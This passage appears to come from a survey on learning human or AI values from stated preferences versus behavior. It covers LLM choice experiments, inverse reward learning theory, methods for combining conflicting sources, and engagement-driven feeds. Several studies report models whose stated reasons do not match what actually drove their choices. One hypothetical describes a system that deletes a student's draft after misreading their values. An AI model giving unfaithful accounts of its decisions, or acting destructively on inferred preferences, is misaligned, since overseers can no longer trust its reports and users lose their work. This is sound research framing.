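The second forecast failed. The researchers gave the models the correct probability of illness and predicted how much their decisions would improve, assuming that the costs implied by those decisions would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so cases with larger predicted improvements tended to improve less. Seeing a probability had made the models less willing to defer, which changed the implied costs. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used costs estimated from the new decisions, but this only explains the result after the fact.

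Costs inferred from behavior can therefore depend on the wording of a prompt, as questionnaire answers do. Both forecasts started from inferred costs, so they don't show whether stated costs would have predicted choices in the new situations more accurately.

### Stated reasons and inferred weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, scored each prediction on data that had not been used to make it. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on all four. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without extended reasoning.

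The researchers used 400 problems of each type to fit a noisy-choice model with one weight per attribute, then predicted the choices in 100 new problems. Suppose the estimated weights are 1.0 for a drug's efficacy and 0.6 for its safety. Drug A is two levels safer than drug B but one level less effective, and they are otherwise equal. Drug A's utility is higher by 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the noisy-choice model gives it a 55% chance of being chosen. The model also implies that safety drove the choice, because safety contributes most in A's favor.

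These predictions were right 80.4% of the time, which is close to the limit because the models were not fully consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the options or attributes, or asked again, two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. A predictor that ignored those changes could be right at most about 84% of the time. Predictions that gave every attribute equal weight were 11% less accurate than those that used the fitted weights.

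The attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice in only 61.0% of cases. Many of the mismatches were small errors, because two attributes had contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases with the narrowest margins between the top two attributes, the named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the widest.

To find out which attribute mattered more when the stated and inferred drivers disagreed, the researchers removed each one from the problem and asked again. Across 314 mismatches from three of the settings, removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows what happens when the information is missing. It favors the inferred weights, although the stated reason also had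 an effect in many cases.

Asking for a single reason also discards much of what a model could report. In a separate session, the researchers asked each model to score how decisive every attribute was, from 0 to 1. The option with the higher total score was the one the fitted weights predicted 76.7% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 80.4%, because it measures agreement with the predictions of the fitted weights, not with the actual choices. It still suggests that stated scores for all four attributes contain much of the same information as the inferred weights. A value-learning system that asks people for reasons might learn more by asking how much each value mattered than by asking which mattered most.

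### Predicting a different kind of behavior

Past choices had an advantage in the diagnosis and drug studies because they were in the same format as the choices being predicted. Predicting a different kind of behavior is a harder test of a source.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, then measured how well the resulting rankings predicted the models' behavior in separate conversations.

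| Later behavior | Relationship with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 donation | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise, more often for less preferred recipients | Correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that would earn money for a recipient | Positive in two models, weakly negative in one, none in two |
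| Performance on complex multi-step tasks | No detectable effect |

The top result is less impressive than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The researchers also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have invited them to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to act on their preferences by refusing. Even so, the link between stated preferences and behavior weakened as the behavior became less like answering the question about preferences.

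The same limit appears in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model compared pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. A ranking fitted to some of these comparisons predicted the others with 94.4% accuracy. But Wang and colleagues report that using the models' preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on how well they performed tasks.

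The preferences may still have been meaningful, since a model that already does its best on every task can't do better when the reward is something it prefers. Wang and colleagues studied choices between tasks, where preferences have more room to affect behavior.

In one experiment, models chose between shorter and longer versions of the same task. They usually chose the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

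Another experiment used what models write freely to predict which questions they choose to answer. The researchers let 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write about anything they liked. Of the 400 essays, 84% were contemplative, on subjects such as memory and attention. The researchers then wrote questions that would produce similar texts, and let the models choose between answering these and answering real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on the essays to every category of Quora questions.

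So what models did when left alone predicted what they chose later. But style may account for part of this result, because the new questions came from a language model, the real ones came from the public, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. Having to carry out a choice also doesn't remove every distortion. Six of the 20 models strongly favored whichever option appeared in a particular position, which the researchers had to correct for. They also didn't ask the models to rank the tasks beforehand, so the study can't show whether stated rankings would have predicted the choices as well.

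In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether simple choices predict behavior in more complicated ones. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of choices, ten established and five new, on questions such as how to split money with someone else or how much to give up for an environmental benefit. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. In one game, each token a player contributed returned less than one token to that player but more than one token to the two players combined.

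In the simple choices, all three models valued the partner's earnings about as much as their own. In the games, their choices implied almost no concern for the partner's earnings and usually less for the environment. The researchers used the weights from the simple choices to predict the final round of each game, when there was no future round to plan for. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than predicted. Weights estimated in one game were still somewhat predictive in the others.

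Both sources here are choices, but they disagree. This is a problem for the view that a system should trust choices over statements, because the system would still have to decide which choices to trust. The commuter's 20 trips may predict the next trip to work very well but reveal little about how they would travel on holiday. All the payoffs were imaginary, so the study doesn't show whether real stakes would bring the two sets of choices closer.

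Instructions also had uneven effects. When the researchers told models to care only about the environment, the models' choices implied an average environmental weight of 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another, and only 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource. A developer who checked only the first game would conclude that the instruction had worked almost perfectly.

### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

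If models act against their stated values because they answer too quickly, reasoning first should help. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with the VALDI framework and 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. For each situation, a model said which of Schwartz's ten values its advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of reasoning. Two other models identified the values in each reply and whether the reply encouraged them.

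The scores below are F1 scores on 500 of the situations, averaged over the labels "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". Random labels would score about 0.30.

| Model | Replying immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash. All the scores are low partly because of how the researchers counted. They treated any value that a reply didn't mention as neutral, so a model that endorsed six values and wrote a short reply about two of them would appear neutral on the other four.

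Correcting the finished reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. The researchers built a system that compared GPT-4o's reply with its stated values and rewrote the reply where they differed. After up to two rewrites, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577, while correcting the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The system checked its drafts with the same method the researchers used to score them, which would inflate the gain. But people who compared the replies without knowing which was which also preferred the rewritten ones about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties.

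Freedman and Toni found a more favorable effect of reasoning, which made GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B better at naming the attribute that drove their choice, whether they were choosing drugs, policies or software. GPT-5-nano improved from 55% to 75% on policies. Ministral-3-14B got worse, but the researchers had to switch to a differently trained version of it to get reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help a model explain a simple choice more reliably than it helps the model express its values in open-ended advice.

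Models rarely contradict a decision they have just announced. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) first used a program to extract each model's conclusion from its written reasoning, and this conclusion differed from the action in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. When the models had to label their decision explicitly, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often extracted an option that a model mentioned and then rejected, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A model's statement about its very next action therefore predicts that action very well, but it comes too late for a system that has to plan ahead.

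### Why prediction doesn't settle authority

A source that predicts choices well contains information about whatever produces them, which may not be the person's values. Predicting every day that the commuter will drive is right 80% of the time, while relying on the stated weight of 0.7 and always predicting the bus is right 20% of the time. The first prediction works equally well if the commuter loves driving, drives out of habit or can't rely on the bus. A system meant to help the commuter would need to act differently in each case.

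People can also accept a prediction about themselves and want it to be wrong. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could see that he took the drug on 19 of 20 days and agree that he will probably take it tomorrow, which is why he wants help.

A value-learning system also affects the choices it predicts. If the commuter's app warms up the car every morning, the commuter will probably drive more, and the app's predictions will become more accurate partly because of its own influence. If the app bought a bus pass instead, the commuter's past trips might no longer predict later ones well. Similarly, showing a probability to Yamin and colleagues' models changed how often the models deferred.

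Predictive accuracy is the right standard for a transport planner who needs to know how many buses to run, but a hospital using one of those models also needs to know how the model should weigh different errors. The weights inferred from the model's past decisions help predict how it will handle the next patient. They don't show whether a missed illness should count as 3 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a judgment for doctors and patients.

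## Can the data show which source is wrong?

The commuter's questionnaire put the weight on sustainability at 0.7, and the 20 trips put it at 0.33. If the trips contained some sign of which figure was wrong, a system could correct that source and keep the other. To see whether they do, suppose the car gets a bonus of h units because the commuter is used to driving:

U(bus) − U(car) = 2w − 1 − h

At β = 4, the trips imply a difference of −0.35. A weight of 0.33 with no habit fits, and so does the stated 0.7 with a bonus of 0.75, since 0.4 − 0.75 is also −0.35. Many other pairs fit too:

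| Sustainability weight | Habit bonus for the car | Predicted bus share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.45 | 20% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 1.15 | 20% |

The first row describes someone who cares little about sustainability but has a habit of taking the bus. More trips like these wouldn't help, because all five rows would still fit equally well.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

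Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is much more general than this. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns those rewards into actions, including habits, biases and false beliefs. A learner has to work out both parts from behavior alone. They give the learner the best possible chance by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

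Even then, every possible reward function fits the commuter's behavior, because for any behavior one can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. If the commuter has such a planner, they might love buses, hate them or care only about something unrelated to travel.

That planner is absurd, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than one that describes the behavior alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines:

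- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at every moment, and always picks the worst option.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, a full account of someone's biases would include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine.

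Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner acts against those wants. If the commuter tends to pick the worse option, with a β of −4, the 20 trips imply a sustainability weight of 0.67. This is almost exactly the weight the commuter stated, so the absurd explanation fits both sources with hardly any conflict.

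The harm could be large because, whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations need longer programs. They also don't show that learning is impossible once a system makes some assumptions about people. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough. To separate the commuter's values from their habits, a system therefore has to add an assumption, and there are several candidates.

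### Assuming a model of the bias

One option is to specify in advance how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs, random error and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. An impatient person values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures their impatience.

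Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 units, and a meal at a vegetarian café two steps farther on is worth 10. From three steps before the donut shop, the donut feels worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café meal 10/6 = 1.67, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut feels worth 6 and the café meal only 10/3 = 3.3, so they go in for the donut. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" person does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

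In one test, a simulated walker chose donuts on two of three trips and took a detour to a café on the third. A learner that didn't model impatience concluded that the walker preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' learner, which did model impatience, gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because the detour made sense only for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split.

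Agreement with human judges shows that the learner interprets behavior somewhat as people do, but not that either interpretation is right. Evans and colleagues want a better standard. In another test, some judges thought the detour happened because the walker was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

This approach assumes that the person's real bias is one the learner considers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that can explain mistakes only by impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. A system acting on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

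### Changing the conditions but not the values

A second option is to observe the person in conditions that should change their behavior but not their values. Suppose an express bus runs on some days and is as convenient as the car. The convenience term drops out on those days:

U(bus) − U(car) = w − h

If the commuter's weight is 0.33 and they have no habit, the difference is 0.33 and they take the express on 79% of days. If the weight is 0.7 and the habit is worth 0.75, the difference is −0.05 and they take it on 45%. Over 20 express days, they would take it about 16 times in the first case and 9 in the second, a large enough gap to make one explanation much more likely than the other.

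The comparison assumes that the habit is equally strong on both kinds of day. If the new bus gets the commuter's attention and halves the habit to 0.37, the second explanation also predicts 79%, and the express days can't show which explanation is right.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. The robot asks the person for extra demonstrations that focus on features they seem to have neglected, such as how close a movement comes to an object. It assumes the same reward function underlies the old and new demonstrations, but treats only the new ones as reliable about those features. An app could ask the commuter to spend a week traveling with emissions in mind. This assumes that the request improves the commuter's attention without changing what they want, or what they want the app to see.

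Choosing the conditions well doesn't help if the learner's model of the person is wrong in all of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes an expert whose behavior is exactly what a slightly different reward function would produce. The learner then settles on that other function, and "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." The commuter's ordinary trips are an example, since a constant habit produces the same choices as a lower weight on sustainability.

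### Learning from trusted cases

A third option is to start with cases where someone already knows what the person wants. Suppose the commuter sometimes goes to a stadium where parking is terrible, so the bus is one unit better on convenience as well as on sustainability. The difference is then w + (1 − w) − h, or 1 − h, whatever the weight is. The commuter takes the bus on 98% of these trips with no habit and 73% with a habit of 0.75. The system can measure the habit at the stadium and subtract it from the trips to work.

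This assumes that the bus is better for this commuter on both counts, and that the habit is as strong on an evening out as on the way to work.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, with and without random error. A neural network learned how each kind planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In a second version, the network was given no rewards but started as a near-perfect planner and adjusted from there. Each score is the share of the available reward that a system would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 kinds of simulated person.

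| Assumption about how the person plans | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 67% |
| By the noisy-choice model | 80% |
| As learned from cases with known rewards | 90% |
| As learned, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| As learned, with no starting point | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without known rewards or an assumption of competence, the network learned almost nothing useful, even from 8,000 examples.

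The two successful versions lost some reward because the network was an imperfect planner. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the reward and the network about 87%. The exact planner also earned at least 96% for four of the five biased people who made no random errors, although it had the wrong model of them. But it earned less than 10% for two of the people who did make random errors. Learning the bias was therefore more useful for avoiding very bad results than for improving good ones.

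Achieving these scores is also easier than learning accurate value weights. A system could do well by finding the best square and staying there, even if it misjudged how the person ranked everything else.

### What a questionnaire can add

A questionnaire is a tempting way to supply the missing information, since the commuter can simply say what they care about. But their answer may have a bias of its own. If b is the amount by which they overstate the weight, the two sources give two equations:

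0.70 = w + b

−0.35 = 2w − 1 − h

The questionnaire adds one equation but also a third unknown, b. If the commuter's answer is accurate, b is 0 and the habit is 0.75. If there is no habit, the commuter overstated the weight by 0.37. A weight of 0.5 with an overstatement of 0.2 and a habit of 0.35 fits the data equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers questionnaires, because answering a question is a kind of behavior. They warn in particular against relying on people's own accounts of their biases. People have blind spots about their biases, and the order of the questions can change how they assess their values.

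A questionnaire can still help if there is independent evidence about its bias. For prices, this evidence comes from studies that compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, and a follow-up question about how certain respondents are can remove much of the bias. A researcher could similarly ask the commuter about sustainability both anonymously and in front of colleagues. If the answers matched, a wish to impress the colleagues would be a less likely explanation for the 0.7, but the commuter might still have exaggerated in both answers to maintain a good self-image.

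Questions about the habit may be more useful than questions about the value. "Did you consider the bus this morning?" asks about a recent event, and people have less reason to exaggerate the answer. If the commuter says no on most days, the case for a habit gets stronger. The system still has to assume that the commuter noticed and remembers, but this is a weaker assumption than assuming they know how much sustainability matters to them.

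### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels and colleagues, who found that language models acted more selfishly in games than in simple choices, tried to estimate the models' preferences and decision errors at the same time. Their formula has terms for how reliably a model picks the better option, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, how often it chooses at random, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. The last term works like the commuter's habit bonus.

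They had much better data than 20 identical trips. Each game had 500 scenarios with different stakes and partners, and the models played 100 of these ten times each. The first round of a game also has no previous action to repeat, so a model's choice in that round is evidence of its preferences that isn't affected by a habit of repeating itself.

The researchers created agents with different aims by giving the models instructions that described 23 sets of priorities. The estimated preferences correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming either that the models followed their instructions exactly or that they planned almost perfectly.

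The instructions are the closest thing here to trusted cases, and the high correlations suggest that the method recovers broad priorities. But when an estimate differs from an instruction, the model may have failed to adopt the priority, or the method may have mistaken an error for a preference. Better predictions can't show which happened, because the opposite explanation would predict the same choices.

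Abels and colleagues also set up the estimation to favor explanations with few errors. This assumption is reasonable and close to the presumption of competence that Shah and colleagues needed, but it doesn't come from the data. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making.

Researchers can also look at how a language model reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She calls either way, but a program making this decision would use the cards in the first case and the opponent's manner in the second. Someone reading the program could tell which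 it used, as long as they correctly understood what its variables stood for.

### Combining sources when at least one is wrong

If none of these assumptions is safe, a system can remain uncertain about which source is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) presents a method for this situation. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One learner infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her choices that she prefers cake. Both are confident, so at least one must be misspecified, meaning that it makes wrong assumptions about how people answer or act. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

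Ordinary pooling would produce a confident estimate between the two sources, as it did with the commuter's 0.44, and the problem gets worse when both sources seem precise. If the questionnaire's 0.70 and the trips' 0.33 each had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the pooled weight would be 0.515, which is 3.7 standard deviations from both. Every possible weight would be very unlikely according to at least one source, but rescaling the combined probabilities to add up to 1 hides this.

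Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the system to become less certain instead. They assume that it has to act now but can learn more later, so it should do something useful while keeping its options open. They look for four properties in the range of reward functions it considers:

- **Mixtures:** each source may be right about some things and wrong about others, so the range should include reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other.
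- **Compromises:** suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5, $6 for 2 and $9 for 1. The range should include weights that favor each of the four, so that the system knows to ask her.
- **Agreement:** if both sources would make a household robot use soap on the dishes, the whole range should do so too.
- **Balance:** the behavior each source favors should come up about equally often, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

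The first and third properties conflict because the more a system relies on the sources where they agree, the less protection it has if both are wrong.

The researchers' algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), blends behavior instead of weights. It has four steps:

1. Pick a random share between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trips, with that share coming from an agent that follows the first source and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
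3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat with new shares, and keep all the resulting reward functions.

For the commuter, an agent that follows the questionnaire takes the bus on 83% of days, and one that follows the trips takes it on 20%. If the questionnaire's share is one half, the blend takes the bus on about 52% of days, which implies a sustainability weight of 0.51. If its share is one quarter, the implied weight is 0.43. The researchers' settings favor shares near 0 and 1, so about 40% of the implied weights would fall below 0.37 or above 0.65. This spread reflects the possibility that the weight might be close to the one implied by either source, whereas pooling gave 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.08.

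Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, every reward function in the collection leads to behavior that is a blend of what the two sources would produce. If neither source would ever lead the system to order the commuter a taxi, no reward function in the collection would either. Second, following any of these reward functions is no worse for the person, on average, than following the worse of the two sources. This second guarantee is weak if both sources are bad. Both guarantees apply only to the environment where the system ran its simulations, because two reward functions that lead to the same behavior in one kitchen may lead to different behavior in another.

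A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that take some weights from each source. The table compares both methods with adding the two reward functions and with a pooling method that assumes errors follow a bell curve.

| Property | Adding | Pooling | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compromises | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement on each feature | No | No | Yes | No |
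| Balance | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The researchers tested these and three other methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it could not undo any step. It avoided steps that would make it harder to satisfy reward functions still in the range.

In the first test, one source strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both mildly favored pasta. MIRD made dough, which is right if the person wants either cake or toast. MIRD-IF kept the flour, which is right if both sources might be wrong about their favorite and the person wants pasta. The test can't show which is better, because that depends on how the sources went wrong.

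In the second test, both sources favored cake, one much more strongly than the other. Every method except bell-curve pooling led the agent to make the cake. Bell-curve pooling estimated the value of cake at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left about a 22% chance that the person disliked cake, so the agent did not make it.

In the third case, one source favored toast more strongly than the other favored cake. The agent should have made dough and then stopped. Adding the reward functions always led to toast, while MIRD and MIRD-IF followed the stronger source least often. With these two methods, the agent sometimes did nothing because the inverse reinforcement learning step had wrongly given dough a negative value.

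All of this took place in one toy environment with no human data. The researchers also didn't test whether the methods help a system ask better questions, though that was one of their main reasons for wanting a wide range.

### Later methods

Brown and colleagues note that MIRD is slow and works only with simple reward functions in small environments. Their own algorithm, LEOPARD, handles larger environments but doesn't become less certain when sources conflict.

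Baur and colleagues found that their system was more vulnerable to faulty demonstrations than to faults in the other three kinds of feedback. Making all four kinds faulty at once did about as much damage as faulty demonstrations alone, so most of the risk came from demonstrations.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest instead keeping every reward function that fits the feedback and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If the commuter's weight could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.70, the safest single guess is 0.515, which can't be off by more than 0.185. Pooling gave the same number, but without this limit on the error. Someone can then decide whether an error of 0.185 is small enough to act on.

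This method assumes that the true reward function fits all the feedback, so it can rule out every candidate when sources contradict each other. The noise-free version of Jeon and colleagues' approach has the same problem.

### What caution costs

A cautious system does worse than one that trusts the right source. Suppose an app plans the commuter's trips. If the stated weight of 0.7 is right, each day in the car leaves the commuter 0.4 units worse off than a day on the bus. If 0.33 is right, each day on the bus leaves them 0.35 units worse off than a day in the car. An app that blends the two sources equally would plan the bus on about half the days.

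| The app's plan | Daily loss if the questionnaire is right | Daily loss if the trips are right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the questionnaire | 0 | 0.35 |
| Follow the trips | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Blending halves the worst possible loss, but it is never the best choice on average. If the two sources are equally likely to be right, following the questionnaire loses an average of 0.17 a day, blending loses 0.19 and following the trips loses 0.20. Given any reason to favor one source, the app would do better on average by following it.

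The case for caution is therefore stronger when the app can soon find out more. If trying express buses for a week or asking the commuter could settle the matter with 1 unit of effort, the benefit would make up for that effort in about six working days. Caution also makes more sense when a mistake is hard to undo. Selling the commuter's car is much harder to reverse than putting them on the wrong bus for a day.

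Doing nothing isn't neutral either. In the simulated kitchen, an agent that did nothing at least kept the flour. But if the app waits until it is sure, the commuter will keep driving most days, just as if the app had decided to trust the trips.

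## Are people better off when systems follow their words or their actions?

A system that predicts someone's choices well may still serve them badly. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that social media feeds tend to do this because systems trained to predict clicks learn mostly from quick emotional reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. The paper offers a framework rather than an experiment. Testing the framework requires measuring how people fare, which most studies of feeds don't do.

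### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a feed could harm users even if the company behind it cared only about their happiness. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

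In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets a value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W. The reflective self takes the impulsive one into account when deciding whether to open the app.

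A visit therefore has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, only impulse keeps the user there, and each item costs W and brings nothing. On average:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
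|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

The last two feeds both hold the user for eight items, but one visit is worth four times as much as the other. A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, it sees visits grow to almost ten items while the benefit to the user shrinks toward zero. Once p passes about 0.83, the benefit would be negative, so the reflective self stops opening the app, just when visits are at their longest.

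Removing all temptation isn't always best either, because tempting content can also be more enjoyable. If every 0.1 added to p adds 0.08 to v, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 5 at p = 0.75.

The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that benefit should be measured only from the reflective self's point of view, so the table understates the benefit to someone who enjoyed the three extra videos and has no regrets. Some behavior is still useful evidence under the model. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so coming back the next day is better evidence of benefit than watching one more video.

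### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had picked, mainly by predicting what the user would engage with, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

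The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
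| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm was clearly better by that measure, but users rated its tweets only slightly higher overall and rated its political tweets lower. The political difference was also modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, a reader would prefer a random recent political tweet to a random one picked by the algorithm about 55% of the time.

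The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about 20. This feed was bound to score well on stated preferences, so its other effects are more informative. It contained more happiness than the algorithm's feed and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content.

But the feed based on users' stated preferences became less partisan mostly by leaving out tweets from the other political side. Readers saw less hostility toward their own side but about as much toward the other. Following people's stated wishes could therefore make their feeds more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. That fix relies on the researchers' judgment about what is good for public debate,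 rather than on users' words or actions.

Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it. The choice was also limited to 20 tweets, about half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people wanted to see.

A later study suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better guides than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, using Schwartz's categories, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified.

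| Behavior | Correlation with stated values, Democrats | Correlation with stated values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts in order to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that the algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so it may respond to an argument by showing the user more posts they object to. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual behavior are thin, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Still, three other actions (following, liking and reposting) did match what people said they valued. A feed could move closer to its users' stated values by giving replies less weight, without surveying them.

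### The news people want and the news they open

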